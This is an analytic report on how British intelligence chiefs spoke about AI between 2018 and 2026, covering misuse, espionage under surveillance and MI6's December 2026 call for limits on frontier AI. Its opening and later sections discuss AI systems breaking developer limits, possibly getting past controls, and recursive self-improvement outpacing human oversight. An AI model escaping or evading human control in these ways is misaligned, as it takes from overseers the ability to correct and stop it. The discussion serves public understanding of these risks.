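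These incidents are good evidence that leading developers cannot always keep their systems within the limits they set. They also suggest that a system can cause trouble without being cleverer than people in every way. They are much weaker evidence that an AI system could permanently escape human control, because an agent that can break a rule, or break into a computer, may still be unable to stop people from shutting it down afterwards.

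The argument's main strength is its modest conclusion. As in 2025, McCallum was asking for attention, not predicting disaster. If each of the first four steps had an even chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be one in sixteen, or about 6%. This figure is an illustration, not an estimate, and it falls in the gap between "remote chance" and "highly unlikely" on the probability yardstick. But 6% is a lot if the possible result is that people permanently lose control of their most powerful technology. Concluding that disaster is *probable* would require all four steps to be nearly certain, and nothing McCallum said supports that.

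The argument also explains why he could not describe the harm in detail. A weak chess player can be confident of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which move will do it, because a player who could predict the move would be as good as the grandmaster. Similarly, it is not a fair objection that nobody can specify how a more intelligent system would get past its controls.

One fair objection is that intelligence is not a single quantity. A system might outthink every mathematician alive and still be poor at deceiving its supervisors or carrying out a plan over several months. Testers need to measure the particular skills that escaping control requires. Conflicts also depend on more than intelligence. Prisons hold people who are cleverer than their guards because the guards have walls, keys and reinforcements. Similarly, people own the computers that AI systems run on and supply the electricity.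 The comparison is only partly reassuring, though. Prisoners cannot copy themselves, and nobody gives them free use of the prison's computers, whereas companies want to give AI agents access to many systems because the agents are so useful.

The appeal to history is weaker than it sounds. If people have never faced a more intelligent actor, they have no record of how such encounters turn out. This is a reason to distrust anyone who is very confident about the outcome. It is also a reason to prepare, because people usually learn to manage a new danger by making mistakes, and an actor that could outthink them might not allow many. But this case for preparing again depends on the steps about control and alignment.

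CNN's report opened with a sentence about AI but, as in 2025, left out what McCallum said about AI as a danger in itself. Misuse is easier to report because it has a culprit, and bioweapons make a better headline than a short argument about intelligence.

### How his wording changed from 2025

The two speeches discuss many of the same topics. The 2025 column below is based on the text posted by Hull & Humber Chamber, and the 2026 column on remarks reported by journalists and commentators.

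| Subject | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | States use AI to improve them | AI is "supercharging" the contest between attackers and defenders |
| Propaganda | Terrorists try to use AI for it; states use AI to manipulate elections | AI produces material tailored to individuals |
| Attack planning | Terrorists "already try" to use AI for weapons research and reconnaissance | MI5 has found would-be attackers trying to improve their reconnaissance and methods |
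| Drones | Not in the AI passage | AI-enabled drones are "a new twist" |
| Biological weapons | Not named in the AI passage | The gravest misuse, though not yet realised |
| AI systems themselves | "Potential future risks" from systems that "may evade" control | A risk in itself, from an actor cleverer than people |
| MI5's response | "We're on the case" | A new centre, AITAC |

In both years he described most misuse in the present tense, but his tense for loss of control changed slightly. In 2025 he placed the risks themselves in the future. In 2026, as Reuters reported his remarks, AI already presented a risk, although he still seems to have placed the encounter with a cleverer actor in the future. These positions are consistent, because a risk can exist before any harm occurs. The exact tense is weak evidence, since the remark is available at length in translation, but it is easier to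 justify spending money on a risk that exists now than on one that may exist later.

His certainty rose more about misuse than about loss of control. He had earlier said that terrorists try to use AI for reconnaissance, and he now said that MI5 has seen them try. On AI itself, he moved from systems that "may evade" oversight to an actor able to outthink people, which is a bolder description of what the technology might become. His advice hardly changed, since he had called it "reckless" to ignore the problem and now called it worthy of serious attention, which is no stronger and may be slightly weaker.

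The bigger difference is that in 2026 he gave a reason to expect that a machine would be hard to control, which was its superior intelligence. The year before, he had only named the risk and said that it would be foolish to ignore it. The explanation may have gaps, but it is the traditional one among people who worry about AI causing human extinction, so he had moved closer to their way of thinking. He did not adopt their conclusion, and the Reuters summary does not mention extinction or stopping development.

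He named more harms in 2026, but nearly all were harms people would do with AI. In the remarks Reuters reported, he did not say what a system that outthought people would do to them. His evidence was also strongest for misuse. He could cite MI5's experience of attack planning, though only in general terms. He conceded that there was no case yet involving bioweapons, which makes his other claims a little more believable, since someone exaggerating would probably have left that out. He offered only an argument for treating AI as a risk in itself. The most relevant evidence on that came from companies and evaluators, and MI5 had no obvious advantage over outsiders in interpreting it.

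### Pandith on algorithms and Adler on preparedness

Pandith approved of most of what McCallum said about AI and thought AITAC made sense, but she complained that he made only "brief nods" to a much older kind of AI, the recommendation algorithms that choose which posts and videos social media users see next. These can lead a teenager from one angry video to a more extreme one until nearly everything on the screen takes the same view. She wrote that these algorithms, together with deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings), were helping to cause a new era of radicalisation.

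He had addressed the subject, referring to "polarizing algorithms" and what they were showing teenagers in their bedrooms. He said that the internet was driving young people towards right-wing terrorism, and cited the case of the 13-year-old. He also made society one of his three kinds of resilience, which put efforts to divide people among the things the country has to withstand. Pandith knew all this and quoted much of it, but she wanted an account of how the algorithms do their damage. She also wanted separate programmes for different age groups, because governments had not done enough to understand how children and adolescents become radicalised.

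That criticism seems right about government policy, but less so about MI5. McCallum's officers investigate people who may be about to commit violence. They do not regulate social media companies or run schools, and a security service that took a close interest in what ordinary teenagers watch would rightly alarm many people. McCallum could still have explained the problem at more length, as he did for AI systems that do not yet exist.

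Her example also bears on his argument from history. A recommendation algorithm is not generally cleverer than its users, but it pursues a goal, usually to keep people watching, and finds ways of reaching it that its designers did not individually choose. If it radicalises someone, that is a modest alignment failure: the goal the company set was a poor substitute for what people wanted. It is not misuse by a terrorist or a machine escaping control, since the company can switch it off at any time. Society has years of experience with this kind of failure, so history is somewhat more informative than McCallum suggested. The record is not very encouraging, because people noticed the harm and had the power to stop it but have still been slow to agree on what to do.

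In the online magazine UnHerd, Dominic Adler questioned whether MI5 could deal with the threats it described. Adler, who worked alongside MI5 on and off for twenty years, wrote that the speech "read like the script of a spy movie" and called the service woefully underprepared. He argued that MI5 stops most far-right plots because the plotters operate online, where it can intervene early. If so, its record against them is a poor guide to how it would do against a more capable enemy who stayed off the internet. He also pointed out that MI5 has to survive in a "cutthroat public spending environment". That gives its head a motive to stress new dangers, including AI.

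McCallum partly addressed preparedness. He announced AITAC, called for a "team of teams" extending well beyond MI5, and said the service was devoting more resources to state threats than it had during the Cold War. The focus on state threats also has a drawback, since officers watching Russian proxies are not available to learn about AI. AITAC is more directly relevant, but its job is to assess threats, not prevent them. To prevent a biological attack, McCallum was relying on guardrails that other people would have to build.

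The point about budgets is harder to answer, because almost any warning from a public body could help it get money, but that does not make the warning false. Two of McCallum's remarks are some evidence against exaggeration. He admitted that no one had yet realised AI's potential for bioweapons, and he spoke dismissively of Russian trolls, which played down a threat that MI5 is paid to counter and embarrassed the Prime Minister. Adler himself described the remark about trolls as the closest he had seen a head of MI5 come to publicly rebuking a serving prime minister.

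## MI6 chiefs on AI and the future of human spying, 2018 to 2025

Ken McCallum's warnings about AI grew out of the threats MI5 investigates, while the chiefs of MI6 started with a worry about their own work. MI6 employees called officers recruit and look after agents, the foreigners who have access to secrets and agree to hand them over. Spies call what agents provide human intelligence. Computers were making it much harder to recruit agents and collect their secrets unnoticed. Between 2018 and 2025, three successive chiefs said roughly the same thing in response, that AI changes how MI6 spies but will not replace human agents.

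### Younger in 2018 and Moore in 2021

Alex Younger gave his second public speech in four years at the University of St Andrews on 3 December 2018. In *MI6 'C' speech on fourth generation espionage*, he said that human intelligence would become "even more important" in an era of AI, because the world was getting more complicated and Britain would always need to understand what people in other countries wanted and intended.

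He also said that the data age posed a "potentially existential challenge" to the traditional methods of a secret service. As an example, he said that bulk data and modern analytics had contributed to the embarrassment of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, after its officers used a chemical weapon in Salisbury that March. The same techniques could be used against MI6.

Richard Moore said in London on 30 November 2021 that there was no longer an analogue intelligence operation, according to extracts in HSToday, a security news site. He said that the people MI6 wanted to reach had online lives and that Chinese-made surveillance equipment was in use around the world, so his officers had to work undetected inside a "worldwide surveillance web". He wanted technology companies to help, a big change for a service that had mostly built its own equipment. The BBC's *MI6 must adapt to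 new technology to survive, says spy chief* called this perhaps a "belated admission" that MI6 risked falling behind, and added that working with outsiders brings a risk of leaks.

### How a data trail exposes a spy

Neither chief explained in detail how databases are used to catch spies. *Hard target espionage in the information era* (Cunliffe, 2021), a peer-reviewed article about spying on Russia and China, describes what an undercover officer faces from the airport onwards.

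When an intelligence officer posing as a business consultant reaches passport control, a scanner records his fingerprints, face or irises and links them to the name in his passport. If he returns three years later under another name, his biometrics will still match the first record. He can therefore use only one identity per country, or per group of countries whose governments share records. Diplomats usually avoid giving fingerprints for a visa, but border officials can take diplomats aside for a longer check and collect their fingerprints then.

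The officials may also look him up online. A real consultant of forty has normally left years of traces, so a profile that began six months ago looks suspicious. A more detailed fake profile is risky too, because face-matching software may connect its photographs to an old graduation picture on a classmate's blog. In *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, Harding calls these traces "digital dust".

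Stolen records can expose intelligence officers who do not appear in them. Chinese hackers took personnel files from the US Office of Personnel Management, but these did not include CIA officers because the CIA keeps its own records. Cunliffe explains that a hostile service could compare the stolen files with the staff of an American embassy and suspect anyone missing from the files.

None of these signs proves much alone, since plenty of honest travellers dislike social media. The danger comes mostly from combining them. Suppose that 10,000 foreigners arrive in a month, ten of them spies, and that 5% of the honest ones have oddly thin online histories. That puts about 500 innocent people under suspicion, which is a lot to follow. If 2% of honest travellers also have something odd in their travel records, and the two oddities are unrelated, only about ten of the 500 will have both. If every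 spy has both as well, half of the twenty remaining suspects are spies. (I.e. these numbers are invented, but the effect is real.)

Cunliffe thinks that officials would usually let a suspicious traveller in and then watch him, since he might lead them to his agents. Officers used to check whether they were being followed by taking long routes through a city and looking out for the same face twice, but that does not work against cameras. The Soufan Center (2021), an American security research group, pointed out that surveillance is hard to detect when nobody has to follow the target physically. Dawn Meyerriecks, then a senior CIA technologist, said that digital surveillance in about 30 countries was already good enough to make physical tracking unnecessary, according to Israel Defense's *Overcoming the New "Bio-Hazards" of the Spying Game*. An architect of one camera system in the Chinese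 city of Guiyang told journalists that it could trace a person's movements back a week and work out whom they frequently met. Tracing contacts is the most dangerous of these capabilities, because an exposed officer may only have to go home, whereas the agent he met may go to prison or be shot.

AI makes all this material easy to search. Biometric Update, a trade publication, notes that a human once had to connect the pieces of information, so agencies had to decide which people were worth the effort. Machine learning removes much of that limit. It can also be applied to old footage, so an officer who gets past today's software may be identified in five years when somebody runs newer software on the same recording.

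But even fairly simple tools can get people killed. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025) describes a case from 2018, when the FBI was investigating the Mexican drug trafficker known as El Chapo. His cartel hired a hacker, who watched people going in and out of the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out an FBI official. The hacker used the official's phone number to obtain call records and locations, then used the city's cameras to follow the official and identify the people he or she met. According to the FBI agent on the case, the cartel intimidated some potential informants and killed others. The audit's account of the case does not mention AI. The audit lists five kinds of trail an enemy can exploit: images, phone signals, payments, travel records and online activity. Some officials at the FBI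 and CIA called the threat "existential", the word Younger had used.

The remedies that Cunliffe reviews all have drawbacks. An officer can travel under his real name, but one failed operation exposes him permanently. Hackers could alter the immigration database, but only if they were confident of not getting caught. Officers could meet agents in a safer country, but Russia restricts foreign travel for more than four million government, military and security staff, including many of the people most worth recruiting. David Omand, a former director of GCHQ, was a little less worried. He told The Strand Group (2020), a forum at King's College London, that traditional human intelligence had become slower and more expensive in a digital world, but not impossible.

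### Moore's argument in Prague

In Prague in July 2023, less than eight months after the release of ChatGPT, Moore made the fullest case for human agents. In *Speech by Sir Richard Moore, head of SIS, 19 July 2023*, Moore (2023) asked whether AI would put services like his out of business, and said he thought the opposite was likely.

He began by arguing that AI would make public information available to everyone, so secrets it could not reach would become more valuable. He also expected AI to make convincing fakes widespread, which would increase the value of accurate, verified reporting.

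His next reason was that agents can do more than collect the particular information an officer sends them to find. They can also notice something important that nobody in London had thought to ask about, and can sometimes influence a decision inside a government or terrorist group. Finally, he said there would "always" be a bond of trust that lets one person confide in another, and that some relationships would stay "uniquely, stubbornly human".

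Moore conceded that AI might come to predict human behaviour better than people can, although MI6's officers were then using it to support their own judgement of how people would behave. If so, a machine could eventually beat experienced officers at judging what a person will do next, one of the skills they are proudest of. Moore argued that predicting someone is different from earning their confidence, which is true, but officers would still be left with a smaller job.

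Moore also said that human intelligence would "increasingly be defined as those things that machines cannot do". This claim is nearly impossible to disprove. By that definition, machines can never replace human intelligence, because anything they learn to do stops counting as part of it. The work left to humans could be most of what MI6 does now or almost none of it. Moore clearly expected it to be a lot, though he also expected machine capability to advance "with startling speed".

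Moore also described AI as a target for spies in the speech. He expected ministers to ask MI6 to find out how hostile states were using AI in "damaging, reckless and unethical ways". This illustrates his own argument fairly well, because outsiders can test a model that a foreign laboratory has released, but someone who works there may know about its unreleased work and what its managers intend to do with it. He hoped for international agreement on AI and admitted that nobody could be sure where its advance would lead, but he did not say that AI systems might escape human control.

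### The joint article with the CIA, and Istanbul

Moore and William Burns, the CIA's director, published their joint article, *Intelligence Partnership helps the US and UK stay ahead*, on 7 September 2024. Burns and Moore (2024) said that their services were using generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, for tasks such as summarising documents. They were also training AI to "red team" their own operations, which means attacking a plan as an enemy would to find its weak points. If pattern-finding software can connect an officer to an agent, it makes sense to run similar software on the plan before the enemy does. The article gave no results, so outsiders cannot judge how well this works. The defenders are also at a disadvantage because they do not know exactly which records the other side holds.

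They wrote only one sentence about human agents, crediting them with stopping bombs and revealing adversaries' intentions. They gave no argument that AI could not do the same.

On the day the article appeared, the two men spoke together at a *Financial Times* event in London. In excerpts published by The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, neither mentioned AI by name. Burns said that a technological revolution was "transforming the profession of intelligence". Moore said that MI6 had copied the CIA by investing in technology start-ups. Most of the conversation was about Ukraine, Gaza and China.

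In his farewell speech in Istanbul, *Speech by Sir Richard Moore, Chief of SIS, 19 September 2025*, Moore (2025) mentioned AI only in passing. He explained why he came back to human intelligence "again and again" in his speeches: "We recruit and run clandestine agents. It's what we do." He said spies had gone from "an analogue world of multiple passports to now ubiquitous surveillance".

Moore also announced that day that MI6 was opening Silent Courier, a portal on the dark web, a part of the internet that lets people hide who and where they are. Anyone with secrets to offer could use it to contact the service. Moore said that many of MI6's best agents had been volunteers. The service had called its central relationship stubbornly human, and it can remain so when first contact is through a web form, since an officer can take over later. But the portal suggests that the human part of the job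 may begin later than it used to.

### Evidence and self-interest

The chiefs' warning that technology threatens their methods is well supported by auditors and academics, who have documented how it can expose spying. That threat is awkward for the head of a spy service to admit to the agents he hopes to recruit.

Their claim that human agents will matter more is harder to establish. Moore's point about scarcity seems right, but it supports the value of secrets in general rather than of agents in particular. If every government can use AI to search everything public, the advantage goes to whoever has private information, whether an agent or a hacker obtained it. Moore partly acknowledged this in Prague by mentioning "technical operations" alongside human agents.

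A better reason for using human spies is that they can learn a leader's intentions. A hacker can steal an invasion plan, but armies plan many invasions they never launch. Someone close to the leader may know whether he means to go ahead. A recent example is the warning that Britain and the United States gave before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when, Burns said, almost every other service thought Putin was bluffing. Neither chief said, or could be expected to say, how much of the warning came from agents and how much from satellites or intercepted messages.

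The historical record of human spying is also less flattering than the speeches suggest, as agents with very good access were rare long before facial recognition. Cunliffe writes that during the Cold War the CIA never penetrated the top of the Kremlin and, as far as the published record shows, ran only one noteworthy agent entirely inside Moscow. MI6 ran its prized agent Oleg Gordievsky in Copenhagen but avoided contacting him when he returned home.

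In Istanbul, Moore gave one example of influence. MI6 had built a relationship with HTS, a Syrian armed group, a year or two before it overthrew Bashar al-Assad, and this helped British officials return to Syria within weeks. A chatbot probably could not have done this. The example shows the value of a long relationship, though with a group rather than a secret agent.

AI is most likely to test the argument that spying depends on trust between agent and handler. Robert Hanssen, an American intelligence officer who spied for Russia, did enormous damage without ever meeting his Russian handlers. Cunliffe reports that two CIA veterans disagree about how much this proves. Robert Wallace, who once ran the agency's gadget laboratory, treats Hanssen as something of a model for modern espionage. David Gioe replies that Hanssen was a professional who could dictate his own terms, and that most agents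 need more reassurance than they can get through a screen.

*The Digital Case Officer* (2025), by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, considers whether software could do some of the work of reassuring recruits. It covers persuasive dialogue, emotional computing and digital personas. According to a summary by NewsUSA (2025), AI could hold hundreds of early conversations with possible recruits at once and tailor a pitch to each person's grievances. The think tank still wants people to make the final decision to recruit, and says that AI should support officers rather than replace them. But officers who used to spend months getting to know a few people might instead take over hundreds of relationships that software had started. Moore's claim that one person confides in another would then be true only of the later stages, and some recruits might not know when an officer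 had replaced the software.

Thomas Mulligan, a RAND researcher who served in the CIA from 2008 to 2014, agrees with the chiefs. His *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will produce so much fabrication that intelligence services will depend more on sources whose reliability they have tested over years. He also expects AI to make electronic messages less secure. Officers would then return to dead drops (leaving something in a hiding place for someone to collect) and brush passes (handing it over while walking past), as Defense One's *AI may revive old-school tradecraft even as it transforms intelligence work* (2026) reported.

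Both points need qualification. A reliable agent can still photograph a forged document in good faith, and the old techniques put officers back on streets that have cameras. In 2018 journalists reported that China and Iran had arrested and executed CIA agents after finding flaws in the agency's online messaging system, so going back to the old methods is understandable. But each approach has its risks, and which is worse probably depends on the city.

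The columnist David Ignatius expects human spies in the field "will become rare". A Cipher Brief article quotes him but argues the opposite, on the grounds that a thing's value depends on the extra benefit it brings. If AI makes secrets from human sources more valuable and also makes sources much harder to protect, MI6 could end up with fewer agents who each matter more, which would partly reconcile the two positions. Cunliffe suggests that one agent in the inner circle of Putin or Xi might justify billions of dollars of spending. The chiefs tend to speak as if human spying will continue much as before because it is becoming more important, which doesn't follow.

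They also have reasons to take a hopeful view. Younger told the students that he wanted talented young people to join. Moore used his speeches in Prague and Istanbul to invite Russians to spy for Britain, and according to Capital Brief, he said that appearing with Burns could help recruitment. A chief who is asking people to risk their lives by contacting MI6 can hardly tell them that software may soon replace them, or dwell on the risk. In Prague, Moore promised that agents' secrets would "always be safe with us", a very strong promise to make about records and footage that somebody else controls.

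An honest person could hold the same view out of habit. Stanford HAI's *Re-Imagining Espionage in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview about why American agencies resist change, includes a former officer's observation that people assume information is valuable because it was expensive. People must be tempted to assume the same about information that someone risked their life to get. The chiefs and Mulligan may well be right, but most prominent defenders of human spying have done it for a living, and the evidence that would settle the matter is secret.

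### Metreweli and "human agency" in December 2025

Blaise Metreweli gave her first speech as chief on 15 December 2025. Engelsberg Ideas' *The evolving world of MI6* reports that she spoke in the chief's private dining room, in front of a portrait of the first "C", Mansfield Cumming. She had spent the previous four years as "Q", MI6's head of technology, and had studied psychology and AI.

In *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025*, Metreweli (2025) said MI6 would use AI "to augment, not replace, our human skills", which is very nearly what Moore had said in Prague. She said officers would become as comfortable with computer code as with human sources. She also described a foreign agent who had worked with MI6 for decades and, when she asked why, cited the service's values and integrity. The story is presumably true, though agents who work for money or out of resentment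 would be less suitable examples for a speech.

Moore had mostly discussed what AI would do to spying and how hostile states might use it. Metreweli added a concern about who holds power, saying that control over advanced technologies was moving from states to corporations "and sometimes to individuals". She also spoke of a time when "some algorithms become as powerful as states", and warned that highly personalised tools could then become a new means of conflict and control.

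She did not explain the comparison with states. The most natural reading is that the owners of algorithms have some of the power of states without being subject to elections or treaties. This fits her remark about corporations and the rest of the speech, where she complained that algorithms "flatter our biases and fracture our public squares" and asked people to be alert to those that provoke fear. She seems to have been describing the recommendation algorithms behind social media feeds, which their owners still control. The comparison could also mean that an AI system acts for itself and rivals a government, but the rest of the speech gives less support to that reading.

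If she is right, MI6 faces the awkward question of whether to spy on companies. Its usual targets are foreign governments and terrorists, but companies, many of them in friendly countries, now make some of the most consequential decisions about technology. She said her officers must be able to anticipate the wider effects of new technology. She did not say they would spy on technology companies, and she named none.

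Metreweli built her whole speech around "human agency", people's ability to make choices that count. Moore had used the phrase in 2023 as something of a pun, calling MI6 an agency "dedicated to preserving human agency". Metreweli applied it beyond spies, to schoolchildren learning not to fall for manipulated information and to citizens checking their sources. The Cipher Brief's *Human Agency in a Technology-Mediated World*, by a former CIA deputy director for digital innovation who had worked with her, praised her for choosing this theme over a conventional survey of threats. This focus also made the speech less specific. She gave no example of AI taking a decision away from anyone, and did not say which decisions people should refuse to hand over.

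She also did not warn that AI might escape human control. McCallum had done so two months earlier, and she would come much closer to doing so in Doha in December 2026. She quoted McCallum, but on the benefits of openness. Near the end she said that human choices "still determine the shape of the world", whereas McCallum's warning was about the possibility that they might stop doing so.

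## MI6's December 2026 call for limits on frontier AI

Blaise Metreweli gave her second public speech as chief of MI6 on 5 December 2026 at the Doha Forum, an annual policy conference in Qatar. This time she warned that AI might advance beyond human control, and she asked governments and AI companies to take specific steps in response.

In *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, Metreweli (2026) focused on conflict, technology and trust, and spoke at length about Russia's war in Ukraine. She argued that states already struggle to judge how to respond to sabotage and other hostile acts short of war, because no settled rules cover them. If states add autonomous tools to that confusion, she said, "we may face unprecedented danger".

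### The week before the speech

In late November, hackers attacked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits. The department took its online services down on 26 November. Payments continued, but some services were still offline when Metreweli spoke.

On Monday 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, discussed the attack with the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who question prime ministers. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that Burnham first said the speed and nature of the attack indicated AI tools, then that the government was "confirming" it. Downing Street's written statement used the weaker word "suggested". Ministers named no suspect, and did not say which agency had made the judgement or whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself.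 Speed alone is fairly weak evidence of AI use, since hackers were automating attacks with ordinary software long before they had AI. Officials may well have better evidence that they cannot publish.

Burnham also told the committee that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The rise is probably too steep to be explained by victims becoming quicker to blame AI, though some may have.

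His main warning was about AI that improves itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" that he wanted other countries to accept:

- People can control AI systems, tell when they are going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
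- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He read to MPs from a letter dated 29 November from the AI Security Institute (2026). The institute's leaders believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also told him that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

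In the same week, King Charles gathered industry executives and published principles for developing AI responsibly. The National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, joined AI companies in warning that AI could undermine the digital defences of banks, governments and infrastructure. By the time Metreweli reached Doha, the Prime Minister had already put the idea that AI might escape human control on the front pages.

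### Weapons, infrastructure and codes

The Jerusalem Post's *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI threats*, a Reuters report, quotes her main statement on misuse. She said MI6 and its partners were tracking "emerging, potentially catastrophic risks" in which AI might speed up access to chemical, biological or autonomous weapons. AI might also help people attack critical national infrastructure and the cryptography society depends on.

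She did not report any case of these or say how likely they were. The Associated Press report in Newsday attributed the danger to "rogue actors", but in the sentence Reuters quoted, she did not say who would do these things, so it could also cover states.

Her list mixed different kinds of problems. With chemical and biological weapons, the fear is that a model would make an attacker more capable. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person making the decision, so the AI is part of the weapon. Many armies want such weapons and can pay for them, and a chatbot's refusal to give dangerous advice would do little to stop them.

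Cryptography is the least familiar item and could affect the most people. Banks and messaging services protect data with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. If an AI system found a fast way to solve one of these problems, every product that relied on it would become vulnerable at once. Engineers would need years to replace the encryption everywhere, and a spy service that had stored old encrypted messages could start reading them. The NSA's warning makes this concern more credible, although British and American agencies share so much intelligence that the two warnings may rest on the same evidence.

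On cyberattacks, she said that defenders had been racing in recent weeks to repair AI-discovered flaws before attackers could use them, according to Al-Monitor. She then forecast "a period of broad, complex cyber disruption ahead".

The forecast follows fairly directly from the race. An AI system can find flaws much faster than companies can fix them, partly because a hospital or power station cannot shut everything down each time a fix is released. A burst of discoveries creates a backlog, even if only well-meaning people make them. But Metreweli gave no dates and no measure of "broad", so it would be hard to show later that she was wrong. She gave the ordinary advice that states, businesses and individuals should "act now" and follow their national cyber security guidance.

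She also expected Russia to spend far more on misinformation and on manipulation that AI tailors to individuals. Her example was a made-up story about a call between Burnham and the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Reuters does not say that AI was used to create it.

### How AI could build better AI

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the work of building more capable AI systems. It would go roughly like this:

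1. A company uses its current model for part of the research behind the next one, such as writing code, designing experiments and interpreting the results.
2. The next model is better at research, so the company gives it a larger share of the work.
3. The model after that arrives sooner as a result, and is better again.
4. People do less and less, until they only set goals and approve results.
5. Eventually models set the goals too, or they produce so much work that a person's approval means very little.

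Companies have taken the first step. According to the AI Security Institute's letter, cited in *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's models led 26% of the company's research work in August 2026, with a human watching.

A rough calculation shows what a share like that could do to the pace. Suppose that a research project takes 100 days and that AI takes over 26 days' worth of the work. Even if the AI finished its part instantly, people would still need the other 74 days, so the project would go only about 1.35 times as fast. At a share of 90% it would go up to ten times as fast, and at 99% up to a hundred times. The last few tasks that need people therefore matter enormously, and a company could go from a modest speed-up to a huge one without much warning. (Anthropic's 26% may not be a share of *time*, and its models may be doing research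 that nobody would otherwise have done, so 1.35 is not an estimate of its actual speed-up.)

Whether the process then keeps accelerating depends on how much each model helps build the next. If the first model took twelve months to build and each later one took half as long as the one before, a company could in theory build any number of models within two years. In practice it would run short of chips or electricity first. Experiments also take computing time, which researchers can reduce but not eliminate. If the easy discoveries run out, each model will help less than the last, and progress will speed up for a while and then level off.

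People could lose control of AI well before any of these limits applied. Researchers now test models and read their work. If models designed the tests and did more work than anyone could read, a flaw in one model might pass to its successors unnoticed.

### How strong a claim "imminent" is

Metreweli said that "with imminent recursive self-improvement" the world needed mechanisms to ensure that AI capabilities "don't surge beyond our ability to oversee or control them", Newsday reported. In this wording, she assumed that recursive self-improvement was coming soon and used it as a reason for the mechanisms. None of the reports of the speech includes a date for it or any evidence that it is imminent.

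The strength of her claim that recursive self-improvement was "imminent" depends on what she meant by the term. *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* (Lin, 2026), a *Fortune* article, defines it as AI helping to build better AI. By that definition it had already begun, and "imminent" was out of date. The AI Security Institute used the term more strictly, for AI that builds more capable AI without any human involvement. By that definition "imminent" is a very strong claim, and on the published evidence nobody could be confident that it was true. In a letter quoted in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the institute called it "highly uncertain" whether AI could do this. A chief who followed the probability yardstick could not have described something that uncertain as "imminent".

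The letter also contains the best argument for her position. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, an article for the website Politics.co.uk, quotes its warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". If that is right, governments that wait for proof will act too late. This is a reason to prepare in case an acceleration is near, but it is not evidence that one is. Her request for mechanisms holds up without the claim that an acceleration is near.

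Metreweli may have known something that the public did not. She said that MI6 was "with the labs" and "in the room" for debates about safety, which gave it "an unusual and privileged view". Lin reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than one in ten. Like Metreweli, he worried that AI might improve its successors faster than people could learn to control them.

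That closeness to the labs also makes her warning less independent. Burnham told MPs that his intervention came partly from talking to the companies, and the institute quoted Anthropic's figures. If MI6 had been listening to the same people, the three British warnings that week came partly from the same sources. MI6 could add most by finding out what secretive laboratories abroad were doing, as Sir Richard Moore had hoped in 2023, but Metreweli disclosed no such findings.

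### Hotlines and shared incident reports

Metreweli wanted Britain and China to agree on crisis hotlines, incident reporting, testing, and the principle that humans stay in control. She said that China posed a challenge to British security but that the two countries "need not agree on everything".

China matters here because its companies lead in open-weight AI. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download and run it. Alibaba said in August that people had downloaded its Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months, according to Lin. British rules could do little about a dangerous model already on computers around the world.

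The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, as The Peninsula's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reported. Britain had no equivalent. Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6’s chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026) notes that the MI6 chief announced no agreement or timetable, and that the 2023 Bletchley declaration, which Britain and China both backed, did not create a hotline.

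Suppose that an AI agent on servers in China began shutting down computers in British hospitals. Officials in London would have to decide quickly whether Beijing had ordered it, a criminal was responsible, or a company had lost control of its own system. A phone call could help them find out, and Chinese officials might be able to stop the agent. But a government that had ordered the attack would also say it was an accident, so a hotline works best when both sides fear the same thing. Metreweli offered a little evidence that adversaries sometimes share Britain's fears. She said that MI6 used "quiet channels" to reach them and that they were often just as concerned about how the world was changing, though she didn't mention China or AI in that passage.

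In December 2026, AI incident reporting was mostly voluntary. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Concerning New AI Behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or worrying behaviour in September and introduced a framework for investigating and disclosing others. In a letter on the UK Parliament website, a committee asked ministers what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, which is a separate matter from requiring AI developers to report what their own models do.

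Sharing reports between London and Beijing was only a proposal. A report detailed enough to help another government prevent an incident might also show that government how to cause one.

### Testing before release

She asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent evaluators test the most advanced models before release, to put defenders first when a model has serious offensive abilities, and to keep a human at the decision point.

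Some independent testing already took place, notably at the AI Security Institute. In October 2026 Anthropic also gave six researchers from METR about as much access as its own risk assessors have. Lin reports that METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, although the company can withhold some kinds of information, such as customer data. The MP Liam Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted a lot of an evaluator's published evidence. Metreweli wanted every leading developer, including the Chinese ones, to accept outside testing before release. The government had offered the institute's help to companies and other countries, but Downing Street's statement would not compel any company to accept it.

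"Released models cannot be recalled," she said. "It is a one-way door." This is true of open-weight models, because people keep their copies. A company that runs a model only on its own computers can withdraw it, but it cannot undo any harm the model has already done.

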